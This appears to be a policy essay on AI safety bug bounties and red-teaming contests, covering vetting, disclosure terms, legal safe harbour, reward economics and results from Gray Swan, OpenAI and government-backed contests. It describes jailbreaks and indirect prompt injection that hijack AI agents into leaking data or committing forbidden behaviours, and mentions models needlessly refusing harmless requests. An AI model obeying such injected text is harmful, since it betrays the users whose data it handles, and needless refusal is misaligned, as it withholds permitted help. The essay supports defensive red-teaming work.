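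Vetting limits who sees dangerous questions and, if an attack works, dangerous answers. It also keeps the number of submissions manageable. Anthropic (2025) gave this reason for making a bounty invitation-only, saying it wanted to give timely feedback. But a rule that favours experience excludes talented people without it, some of whom might have found flaws.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests giving such people a trial in an environment that contains no sensitive information. They could attack a harmless target and explain how they adapted their approach, and a language model could do some of the grading. For example, a sponsor might train a model to keep a recipe secret and admit anyone who extracts it. This would test skill at finding jailbreaks but not knowledge of biology, so the sponsor would still need some biologists to judge the answers.

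Selection can also be unfair. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into the company's access programmes. Some applicants without connections heard nothing back. The evidence came from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, so it shows what some researchers believed, not how often connections helped. Published criteria and a deadline for replies would help whether or not the impression was correct.

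Sponsors can give testers access to a live system or, as Anthropic did in May 2025, to unreleased safeguards. Early access lets the developer fix a weakness before anyone exploits it. Testing a live system is more useful for checking whether the safeguards attackers face now still work. OpenAI required biology applicants to already have a ChatGPT account, while Anthropic gives its testers free access so they don't have to pay for the thousands of messages they may send.

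### What participants may publish

Participants in OpenAI's biology bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement, which under the 2025 and April 2026 terms covered all prompts, model responses, findings and communications. Anthropic lets participants reveal that its programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to disclose the questions, the safeguards, other participants' identities or any jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may keep, share and publish their submissions indefinitely.

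Keeping the questions and working prompts secret limits the spread of weapons advice and keeps the test usable. Permanent secrecy is harder to justify for a jailbreak that no longer works. A ban on sharing is also a problem when the same technique works on several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* notes that companies do not by default pass such reports to one another, so the finder has to tell each company separately. Anthropic's participants would need its consent to do so.

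The rules on publishing ordinary software flaws are more generous. Under its public security bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish their findings if they agree on the timing with the company, and it promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws elsewhere. Google, which sums up its policy as "we buy bugs, not silence", asks for reasonable notice before publication.

A sponsor could combine the two approaches. Participants would keep the questions and dangerous answers secret permanently, and the technique secret until the developer had blocked it or a set period had passed. They could tell other affected developers at once. They could also publish how long they spent, how many questions they got the system to answer and whether the developer paid them. These facts would help an attacker little, and without them outsiders have to rely on the developer's own account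 of the results.

### Legal protection

Attacking a model usually breaks its terms of service, even when the attacker means well. Longpre and colleagues warned that a developer could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers, or under copyright law for getting around technical protections. They also knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was testing whether its image generator copied existing work. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars.

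A 2024 paper divided safe harbour into a company's legal promise not to sue researchers and its technical promise to try not to suspend their accounts and to restore any it suspended by mistake. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supported the idea and noted that more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour.

Criminals might pose as researchers to gain protection. Longpre and colleagues replied that protection would depend on how people had behaved, which a court could examine afterwards, and that anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. This works less well for account suspensions than for lawsuits, because a company has to decide whether to block a suspicious user while the attack is going on. They suggested that universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies could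 offer a proper appeal.

Companies have gone further in promising legal protection. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper. In a 2024 copy of its Bugcrowd bounty page, the company promised to protect such research even though it would earn no reward. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18% of the others.

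HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* treats good-faith testing as authorised, waives conflicting terms of service and promises not to sue or report the researcher. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will state that the research was done in good faith. People who withhold findings until they are paid, or who copy the system to build a competitor, may fall outside the definition of good-faith research. New programmes on the platform get the older safe harbour for security research by default, but have to opt in to the one for AI.

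Many of these promises are weak on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues objected in 2024 that Meta and Anthropic kept that decision to themselves. HackerOne advises that a company should not decide alone, and that both sides should look to common standards if they disagree. Anthropic's public security policy of May 2026 still protects only those who qualify "in our sole determination", so a researcher whose findings embarrassed the company would have reason to worry.

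Accounts remain less well protected. HackerOne's statement waives terms of service but contains no promise to restore a suspended account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and upheld 42,000 of the 398,000 appeals it received, or about one in ten. The figures do not show how many of those users were researchers, but at that scale some testers are likely to lose accounts by mistake. A sponsor can reduce the risk by giving participants a separate connection for testing, as Anthropic does, and a named person to contact if it stops working.

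No company can waive criminal law. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Some images are illegal to generate for any purpose, so rules should forbid testers from trying to generate them.

Companies can offer the remaining protections without new laws. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that they publish explicit permission to test and promise not to retaliate, provided researchers disclose responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. It makes sense for that permission to cover more than the findings eligible for payment, because a tester looking for one flaw often finds another. If a foundation or government body sponsors a bounty on someone else's model, the developer needs to sign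 the promise too, because the sponsor cannot waive the developer's right to sue.

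## Setting the reward

People deciding whether to try for a bounty have to estimate their chance of success, multiply it by the reward, and compare the result with what they could earn elsewhere in the same time. If the sponsor pays only the first person to succeed, participants also have to guess how many others will try.

### What a tester can expect to earn

Suppose a developer offers $25,000 for a universal jailbreak and 20 people try to find one. Each spends 80 hours, has an independent 10% chance of success, and could have earned $100 an hour doing something else. The attempt costs each of them $8,000 in forgone earnings.

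If the developer pays only the first finder, a tester's expected pay is well below 10% of $25,000, because two people will succeed on average and one of them will get nothing. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, give a simple formula for a search in which every finder is equally likely to win. Each searcher's chance of winning is the chance that anyone succeeds, divided by the number of searchers:

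expected pay = R × [1 − (1 − p)^n] / n

Here R is the reward, p is each tester's chance of success and n is the number of testers. With 20 testers, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, so each has a 4.4% chance of winning and would earn about $1,100 on average.

| Offer | Each tester's expected pay | Developer's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 to the first finder | $1,100 | $22,000 |
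| $50,000 to the first finder | $2,200 | $43,900 |
| $25,000 to the first finder, $5,000 to each later one | $1,380 | $27,600 |
| $25,000 to every finder | $2,500 | $50,000 |

None of these offers has an expected payout close to $8,000. Competition is only part of the reason, since even a lone tester with a 10% chance of success could expect only $2,500. OpenAI made the attempt more attractive when it doubled its biology reward to $50,000 in July 2026, but on these assumptions it would still be a poor way to earn a living.

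To cover everyone's time, the developer would have to offer about $182,000 to the first finder or $80,000 to every finder. Either would cost $160,000 on average, the same as hiring all 20 people at $100 an hour. A bounty is cheaper than a contract only if it attracts people who are unusually skilled or fast, who enjoy the work, or who overestimate their chances. In this example, someone competing against 19 ordinary testers would need about a 73% chance of success to justify 80 hours of work, or would have to finish in 11 hours with the ordinary 10% chance.

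### Duplicates and partial awards

A sponsor rarely knows in advance how much work a flaw takes to find, how many people will compete, or how likely they are to report the same flaw. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016) notes that it is hard to set a reward without this information.

Overlap between testers' methods can matter more than the size of the reward. If all 20 testers used the same methods, so that they all succeeded or all failed, each could expect to earn only $125, and the developer would have a 10% chance of learning about the weakness instead of 88%. Paying only the first finder gives testers some reason to try unusual methods, but also a reason to rush through the obvious ones first.

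The hunters surveyed by Akgul and colleagues ranked duplicate reports among the five biggest challenges of bounty work. Five of the 24 people interviewed suspected companies of using tricks to avoid paying. Four said it helped when a company added them to the original report, even without a reward, because they could see that the company was telling the truth about the duplicate. Adding them costs the sponsor almost nothing. Paying later finders $5,000 each raises a tester's expected pay by only about $280 in the example, so it too is mainly useful for showing good faith. A sponsor who pays later finders has to stop people from passing a working method to their friends, perhaps by paying only for reports that arrive within a few days of the first.

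Partial awards can make a bigger difference. Suppose each tester also has a 30% chance of getting the model to answer some but not all of the questions, and the developer pays $5,000 for that. This adds $1,500 to each tester's expected pay, more than doubling it, and costs the developer $30,000 on average. OpenAI's biology bounty offers smaller awards for partial success, but only at OpenAI's discretion, so applicants cannot include them when calculating their expected pay. A fixed award for, say, three questions out of five would be more persuasive.

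Sponsors have other ways to reduce testers' risk of earning nothing. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) models a bounty in which the organiser plants artificial bugs, chooses how hard they are to find and sets separate prizes for them. In an AI bounty, a sponsor could hide a harmless secret in the system, giving a capable tester a good chance of earning something even if the real safeguards held.

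A sponsor who doesn't know how much to offer could start low and increase the reward until somebody claims it. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* describes an auction in which the reward rises steadily and only the first person to report a flaw gets it. A tester who has found a flaw might wait for a higher reward, but would risk someone else reporting it first. That risk is small when there are few testers, so the auction would probably work badly in that case.

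### How many people to invite, and what to offer them

In the model by Gersbach and colleagues, people search only if the expected reward covers their costs. Inviting more people reduces everyone's chance of winning, so some decide not to search, which can even lower the chance that anyone succeeds. In one example, that chance falls from 31.1% with two invited people to 29.2% with four, before rising again. The effect is small and disappears when the target is hard enough to find, so the sponsor of a difficult jailbreak challenge has little reason to limit the number of participants for this reason.

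Inviting a large crowd does not guarantee success, however. In another example, each searcher has a 50% chance of finding the target, and people's costs range from a quarter of the prize to one and a quarter times the prize. The chance that someone finds the target is 48% with ten invited people and 74% with 100, and it stays below 80% no matter how many people the sponsor invites. When costs range from nothing to the full value of the prize, inviting 100 people gives a 99% chance. Having a few people who would search for almost nothing can therefore improve the chance of success more than inviting many more people.

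For a very large crowd, Gersbach and colleagues also derive the reward that leaves the sponsor best off:

R = W × c × ln(Wp/c) / (Wp − c)

W is what the finding is worth to the sponsor, and c is the lowest cost at which anyone will search. If a universal jailbreak is worth $1 million to the developer, the cheapest attempt costs $8,000 and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the best reward is about $220,000. About 25 people would search, with a 92% chance that at least one succeeds. If the jailbreak is worth $200,000, the best reward falls to about $122,000 and the chance that someone succeeds falls to 60%. If it is worth less than $80,000, no reward is worth offering.

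The formula assumes that testers know their odds, but few do. It also shows why a developer that counts only the damage to its own business will offer less than a government would for the same flaw.

### Google's 2024 reward increase

The best evidence on how people respond to higher rewards comes from Wang and colleagues' analysis of Google's internal records. Rewards in Google's main security bounty had barely changed since 2013. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010, but did not raise rewards for the least important products.

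Wang and colleagues counted 957 vulnerabilities reported by 487 people between January 2023 and December 2024, after merging duplicates and leaving out flaws found through grants or in-person events. They compared these with 367 vulnerabilities reported by 199 people to two other Google programmes that had not changed their posted rewards. They ended the main study in December 2024 because AI tools for finding bugs became popular in 2025 and other companies raised their rewards.

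After the payment increase, the number of vulnerabilities in the main programme rose about 37%, from 35.4 to 48.3 a month, while the number in the comparison programmes rose 11%. The average payment in the main programme went from $1,507 to $4,175. Elasticity measures how strongly people respond to pay, and is calculated by dividing the percentage change in vulnerabilities by the percentage change in average payment. An elasticity of 0.2 means that doubling the payment brings in 20% more vulnerabilities.

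| Type of vulnerability | Increase per month | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.9 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 5.5 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| Exceptional report ("high merit") | 3.2 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Most sensitive products ("Tier 0") | 3.0 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The response was strongest for Tier 0, where Google had raised its maximum rewards the most. These vulnerabilities rose from about 1% of the total to about 7%, but there were so few of them, and the interval is so wide, that the estimate of 7.24 is of little use for planning a budget. The overall figure of 0.21 doesn't isolate the effect of a higher price for the same flaw, because the average payment rose partly because people were finding more valuable flaws.

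Google's average payments rose from about $53,000 to $202,000 a month. That is roughly $11,500 for each additional vulnerability, or more if the higher rewards caused only part of the increase in reports. This figure includes the extra money Google paid for flaws that people would have reported at the old rates.

The number of newcomers each month did not rise, but a few newcomers were unusually productive, and none of those few had come from another Google programme. Established participants also found more of the Tier 0 and high-merit flaws. The share of vulnerabilities in Google's ordinary products fell by about half, which suggests that some people moved their effort to better-paid targets.

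It is less certain that the higher rewards caused all of this. When Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, their best estimate was ten more vulnerabilities a month, but the 95% interval ran from eight fewer to 28 more. The evidence was stronger for Tier 0, where the estimated jump was 2.3 a month (p = 0.028). The test could miss a gradual effect, because a difficult flaw can take months to find and people may not hear about a new reward at once.

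Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024, which may have attracted attention. When all cloud flaws were excluded, the overall increase disappeared, although Tier 0 and high-merit flaws still increased. That check is also imperfect, because cloud products had accounted for about 40% of the flaws and a large grant in December drew some of the best researchers away from the remaining programme. It was also impossible to know how many flaws there were to find. Tier 0 and high-merit findings seemed to taper off later in 2025, possibly because people had already found the easier ones.

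On balance, the study is good evidence that higher top rewards bring in more of the most valuable findings, but it does not reliably estimate how many more, even for software.

### Why AI safety findings may respond differently

The same increase in the maximum reward is worth less to someone who has only one chance to win it than to someone who can earn several rewards. Google's bounty hunters can earn rewards across many products, and the 487 people in the study found about two vulnerabilities each on average. A tester in OpenAI's biology bounty has one challenge and may earn nothing for completing most of it.

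Google also had experienced researchers it could draw from other work. The pool of biologists who can test a model's safeguards is much smaller. Paying more may attract some of them, but it cannot quickly increase their number. A scheme that admits only vetted applicants will also turn away some of the people a higher reward attracts.

Payment for software flaws is closely tied to repair. OpenAI's public safety bounty is also tied to repair, with the goal "to reward for bug fixes", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. Under that rule, raising the reward does little to attract reports of flaws that nobody yet knows how to fix.

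The Google data also come from a time when people did most of the searching. If an AI agent cut the work in the earlier example from 80 hours to eight, an attempt would cost $800 and the expected pay of $1,100 would cover it. But rivals would have the same tools. Once somebody is almost certain to succeed, each tester's expected pay is the reward divided by the number of testers. With 200 testers, a $25,000 reward is worth $125 to each. Cheaper searching could therefore make a first-finder bounty less attractive to specialists, even as the sponsor receives more reports.

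### OpenAI's November 2026 increase

OpenAI's maximum reward for a security flaw was $20,000 in 2023, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. OpenAI raised it to $100,000 in March 2025 and also announced time-limited promotions (*Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025). On 2 November 2026, the company mainly raised rewards below the maximum. The midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). A critical flaw in ChatGPT, Codex or the developer platform can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one can still earn up to $100,000.

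OpenAI adds bonuses for high-quality reports, for loyalty to the programme, and for flaws found in newly launched features during short campaigns. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains that OpenAI's example of the largest possible payment starts with $100,000, then adds 30% for a new feature and 15% for quality. The bonus for the highest of five loyalty levels brings the total to $171,925, which implies another 15% for loyalty. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* points out that this is an illustration and OpenAI has not paid anyone that amount.

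In a second example, the payment for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577, the total for a $30,000 base with all three bonuses. A newcomer who sent an equally good report about an older feature would get $34,500.

The quality bonus makes sense because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate and fix the flaw. The loyalty bonus may keep experienced people from leaving, and Google's results suggest they are worth keeping. The loyalty bonus does nothing for first-time participants, who might value guaranteed pay more. OpenAI also applied the new rates to reports it had not yet paid for, and paid the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. If it does so again, researchers will have less reason to hold back a report when they expect rates to rise.

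Safety findings generally earn less:

| Finding reported to OpenAI | Maximum base reward | With every bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional security flaw | $100,000 | $171,925 |
| Critical security flaw in a core product | $30,000 | $51,577 |
| Universal jailbreak in the biology bounty | $50,000 | No bonus scheme |
| Safety flaw in the public safety bounty | $7,500 | No bonus scheme |

OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500 for serious problems that a researcher can reproduce consistently and suggest how to fix, SecurityWeek reported when the program opened in March 2026. An attack that makes an agent leak a user's private data might do as much harm as one that takes over the user's account, yet the reward could be a quarter as large. A researcher who can do both kinds of work therefore has a clear reason to look for security flaws instead. OpenAI is more confident that it can fix security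 flaws, which justifies some difference, but a fourfold gap is hard to defend if the aim is to attract scarce safety testers.

Maximum rewards can also give a misleading idea of what people earn. Days after the safety bounty opened, it had paid two rewards averaging $500, according to Quinn in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. The older security bounty had rewarded 417 flaws, and its average payment over the previous three months was $590.95, less than 1% of the advertised maximum. Two payments are too few to compare the programmes fairly, but both averages were far below what the announcements might lead a newcomer to expect. Before the November increase, the security firm Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a serious flaw that let it read private chats, Punto Informatico reported.

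### What bounty hunters want besides money

Akgul and colleagues surveyed 159 software bug hunters, who rated money as the main benefit of the work, followed by learning, enjoyment and legal protection, and rated free merchandise last. Based on these ratings, a typical hunter would put money above learning only about 53% of the time, but above reputation about 80% of the time.

The low rating for reputation is surprising, because *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* had described it as an important motive, and some bounty programmes rely on it instead of cash. Reputation may have rated low partly because it is mainly a means to something else. Five of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said it helped them get invitations to private programmes, where they expected less competition.

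The hunters interviewed cared more about a programme's scope than its reward when choosing where to work. Most preferred a wide scope because it gave them more places to look. Seven said the published reward table was a poor guide to what they would earn, and one preferred a programme with modest payments because knowing it well led to more successful reports. One hunter sometimes looked for programmes that paid no money, because flaws were easy to find there. A sponsor with a fixed budget might therefore attract more people with several achievable rewards than with one very large one.

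These answers date from 2019 and 2020 and come from people who were already hunting for software bugs, many of whom had published reports. Biologists with good salaries may care less about money, and people who tried bounties and gave up are probably missing from the survey.

Even so, bounty hunters value learning, and confidential AI bounties limit it. Eighteen of the 24 hunters interviewed learned from other people's published reports, which showed how someone had approached a problem. Participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties cannot freely publish such reports or read each other's. A sponsor that needs this secrecy could give testers detailed feedback on their attempts, or let accepted participants discuss methods once a round has closed. Otherwise, it will probably have to pay more to attract the same people.

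## Running a prize contest to attack models

A sponsor who runs a prize contest sets the budget and closing date in advance, whereas the cost of a bounty depends on how many people succeed. The Generative Red Team Challenge, held at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, was an early large public event of this kind. It drew roughly 2,500 people, according to Stormrae (2026), a company that runs its own AI contests.

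Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company that tests models for several large developers, has run the best-documented contests since then. On its website, the Arena, people compete for money by getting AI models to break their rules. The first contest, in September and October 2024, offered $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan counted 631 participants, who made 100,000 attempts against 25 models.

### How the 2025 agent contest worked

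A much larger contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers added to the prize money. Contestants attacked AI agents that had simulated tools. One agent, for example, acted as a medical clerk and could look up patients' records.

The organiser of a prize contest must first choose the models and decide whether to name them. Gray Swan entered 22 models from eight developers under code names, and anyone who tried to identify them risked disqualification. Hiding the names makes participants less likely to all attack the most famous company's model, and makes developers more willing to enter unreleased models. But the public could not find out who made seven of the 22, because the developers asked for those models to stay anonymous after the contest.

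The organiser then writes a list of forbidden behaviours. Gray Swan's list had 44, each with a goal and criteria for success. The medical clerk, for example, was not supposed to reveal one patient's records to another.

AI models judged each submission immediately, and participants who disagreed could appeal to experts at the AI Security Institute, which also helped calibrate the automatic judges. The institute's American counterpart joined as a co-judge, which Gray Swan (2025) announced four days before the contest closed. A small event can use human judges throughout, but this would be impractical for a contest with more than a million attempts. In the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile phone industry's trade body, GSMA, three randomly assigned judges review each submission and two have to approve it.

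Gray Swan released new behaviours and models in four waves, one each Saturday, which gave latecomers a chance to win. The leaderboard counted one success per participant for each combination of model and behaviour, and speed broke ties. Participants could not share successful attacks until 30 days after the contest, and they had to write every attack by hand.

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the page of contest rules, divides the $171,800 as follows.

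| Prize | Total | How Gray Swan divided it |
|---|---|---|
| Most successes | $86,000 | By rank, in three rounds of the contest and overall, with up to 100 people paid for overall rank |
| Share of all successes | $45,000 | Equally among successes, up to a limit |
| First to beat a model | $25,800 | $300 to the first person to get a model to commit all of a wave's behaviours |
| Needless refusals | $10,000 | $500 each to the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that models refused |
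| New participants | $5,000 | $100 each to the first 50 newcomers to succeed |

The prize for needless refusals is a sensible addition, because a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

### What the sponsors got for their money

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, reports that almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded. The prize money came to less than $3 per success. Participants got every model to commit every forbidden behaviour, though some models took much more work than others. Gray Swan (2025) reported that success rates ranged from 1.47% of chats with a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49% with Llama 3.3 70B.

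The sponsors also learned that larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Attacks hidden in material that an agent read while working had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Both rates are high compared with those for individual models because the paper divides successes by user sessions, while Gray Swan's results page divides them by chats. Success rates from different contests are comparable only if the organisers counted attempts the same way.

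The contest's most durable product was a data set of 4,700 attacks. To build it, Gray Swan rechecked the successful attacks with a stricter automatic judge and kept up to five for each combination of model and behaviour. The prize money came to about $37 per attack in the set, not counting staff and computing costs. When Gray Swan tried these attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest, most models failed on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts.

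Developers that co-sponsored the contest received all the attack data, but Gray Swan planned to keep the benchmark's leaderboard private so that developers could not train their models to pass it. Microsoft instead published the attack data from a similar contest on an email assistant, which *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes. Publishing the data helps researchers who have no relationship with a developer, and is easier to justify when the attacks target a simulated assistant rather than a product in use.

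Contest rules should also state what the organiser may do with the data. Gray Swan promised participants in one 2025 contest that it would not train its defences on their attacks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* later reported that the company used Arena data to train both its automated attack tool and a filter it sells to businesses. Both statements may be true, since the promise covered only that contest, but participants who remember it could feel misled.

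### One large prize or many small ones

A simple model shows how the number of entrants affects effort. Suppose the best attack wins $10,000, every attempt costs an entrant $10 worth of time, and all entrants are equally skilled. An entrant's chance of winning is their share of all the attempts. Each extra attempt raises that share by less than the one before, so people stop when another attempt would add less than $10 to their expected winnings. With a prize V, a cost per attempt c and n entrants, that happens at:

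attempts per entrant = (V / c) × (n − 1) / n²

| Entrants | Attempts each | Total attempts | Chance that someone finds a one-in-1,000 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 39% |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 59% |
| 100 | 10 | 990 | 63% |

As more people enter a contest, each one tries less hard, but the best result improves because together they make more attempts. Most of that improvement comes from the first few entrants, so a sponsor who has ten good ones gains little from another 90 like them.

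*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied 9,661 contests on TopCoder, where programmers compete to solve problems for clients. Adding competitors reduced everyone's incentive to work but made an exceptionally good solution more likely. The chance of an exceptional solution mattered more, relative to the lost effort, when it was less clear how to solve the problem. A contest to find new kinds of attack is closer to that case, so it makes sense to let many people in.

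Splitting the prize weakens the incentive to come first. With two entrants and two equal prizes, neither has any reason to try. The effect is small in a large contest. With 100 entrants, dividing the $10,000 in the example into ten equal prizes would reduce total attempts only from 990 to about 943.

Entrants are never equally skilled, however. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) analyzes how best to divide the prize money when each entrant knows only their own ability. A single prize produces the most total effort if each additional unit of effort is no harder to supply than the last. If each unit is harder than the last, several prizes can produce more. Effort probably does get harder in most attack contests, where people compete in the evenings after work.

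Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2016) examined 755 TopCoder contests that randomly assigned 2,775 programmers to groups. Most programmers did worse when they faced more competitors, but the most skilled did better. A single large prize might therefore improve the work of a few experts but discourage everyone else.

The best way to divide the prize money depends on what the sponsor wants to learn. One large prize suits a single hard target, as in Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, because even one success is very informative. Many small prizes suit a contest like Gray Swan's, which had 44 behaviours and 22 models, because the sponsor wants people to attack all of them.

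In 2026, the security company CrowdStrike ran a $100,000 game in which players attacked AI agents, with a single winner in each of three rounds. Choosing one winner per round may be fine for publicity or training, but a sponsor who needs thousands of varied attacks would do better to pay more people.

### Later contests with government evaluators

In late 2025, Gray Swan ran a three-week contest on indirect prompt injection, which means hijacking an agent through text it reads. Participants had to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing. The UK's AI Security Institute was again a sponsor. The institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), advised on the scoring and scenarios.

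Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The table compares these results with those from the earlier agent contest and from a contest Stormrae ran in 2026, in which people tried to persuade a single AI agent to hand over money it controlled.

| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Prize money | Attempts per person |
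|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 62,000 | $171,800 | About 900 |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | 272,000 | 8,648 | $40,000 | 585 |
| Stormrae, 2026 | 14,959 | 64,526 | 5 | Over $28,000 | 4 |

Stormrae had by far the most entrants, and they each put in by far the least effort. Competition may be one reason, but another may be that participants bought credits to play, with 70% of that money going into the prize pool. The prize pool came to about $86 per participant in both Gray Swan contests, compared with $63 in Gray Swan's first contest in 2024. People may keep joining until the average reward falls to roughly that level, but three contests are too few to be sure.

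Success rates in the late 2025 contest ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are hard to apply to products in use. Gray Swan had asked developers to switch off the filters that normally protect their models, which made attacks easier. Participants could also see more of the agent's conversation than a real attacker would.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that models differed sharply in how easily people could attack them, so comparisons like this can help buyers choose between them. It also reports that attacks that worked on the most robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rarely true. CAISI received contest data to improve its own tests.

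The contest then became a regular event, with rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The AI Security Institute also co-sponsored Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, a six-week contest in late 2025 with $100,000 in cash and other prizes for using coding agents to break into computer networks.

On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a $300,000 contest on indirect prompt injection, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. It planned to release new scenarios weekly until 2 November. This time the targets were agents as developers ship them, with safeguards on, which should make the results more useful for judging real products. Anyone caught ignoring an agent that misbehaves during a test is barred from this and future contests.

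Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, said that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did in 2024 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson thinks fewer people are now able and willing to do the work, which may help explain why the prize pool was more than seven times that of late 2025.

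### OpenAI's Kaggle contest

In August 2025, OpenAI offered even more, $500,000, for previously unreported flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download and run. It held the contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Each entry could describe up to five flaws. A panel of experts from OpenAI and other AI companies judged them on severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and how much others could learn from the method.

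Gray Swan's participants could earn money by repeating a successful attack on another model, but a Kaggle entrant gained little from doing so because the panel wanted new findings. Kaggle entrants also had time to investigate a problem and write it up, so the format suited flaws that no one had thought to list as forbidden behaviours, such as a model hiding its intentions. However, they did not get the instant verdicts that let people on the Arena improve an attack within minutes, and they had to trust the panel's judgement.

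Because the model was downloadable, entrants avoided some of the access problems that hamper outside testers. They could run it on their own computers as often as they liked, without risking their accounts, and inspect its internal workings. But OpenAI could not recall copies already downloaded, so the findings were more useful for future models than for fixing that one.

### Easy targets and repeated attacks

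In spring 2025, contestants made more attempts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet than on any other model, 118,905 compared with 76,228 on Llama 3.3 70B, even though Llama was easier to break. About one attempt in 15 succeeded against Llama, compared with about one in 62 against Claude. Contestants earned a point for each success, which gave them a reason to start with the weakest model, but they couldn't score twice for the same model and behaviour. That rule probably explains the number of attempts on Claude, since anyone who wanted to lead had to move on to harder targets.

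The rule stopped working at the top of the leaderboard, where five people tied with 924 successes each. That is 44 behaviours multiplied by 21 models, so they had probably succeeded at every combination that counted, and only speed separated them. Gray Swan also paid the same $300 bonus for being first to beat a model, whether the model was weak or strong.

Attacks on harder models should earn more, because they can also work on other models. In the late 2025 contest, 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus. Microsoft gave more points for harder levels in its contest. A sponsor could also raise the bonus each week for any model that few people have beaten. Organisers of a live event can instead have everyone rotate through all the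 models, as GSMA does.

Copies are harder to prevent. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates only when the text was identical, so an attack with one word changed counted as new. When they later grouped attacks by similarity, they found that one participant had written 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked on 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models.

That person's finding was important because the weakness affected so many systems, but the sponsor had learned about only one weakness, while the headline count suggested 63. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a similar problem with automated attack tools, where training agents on a larger collection of attacks left them easier to hijack. Organisers could pay in full for the first example of a technique and much less for each variation. They could also set aside some money for originality,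 as Gray Swan's *def con 33* contest did on a tiny scale, with four $250 prizes for the attacks that most impressed a panel.

### Who wins the money

In spring 2025, Gray Swan paid 161 people, about 8% of participants. The top ten received $53,712, or 31% of the total, and the other 151 averaged about $780. Some participants earned less than $100 and received no cash, because Gray Swan carried those amounts forward.

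Prizes were spread widely, so the leaders did not take most of the money, although they did much of the work. In the late 2025 contest, the 50 busiest participants accounted for about 88% of attempts and successes. A sponsor should publish this figure with the number of participants, because the total of 464 people alone makes the testing look much broader than it was.

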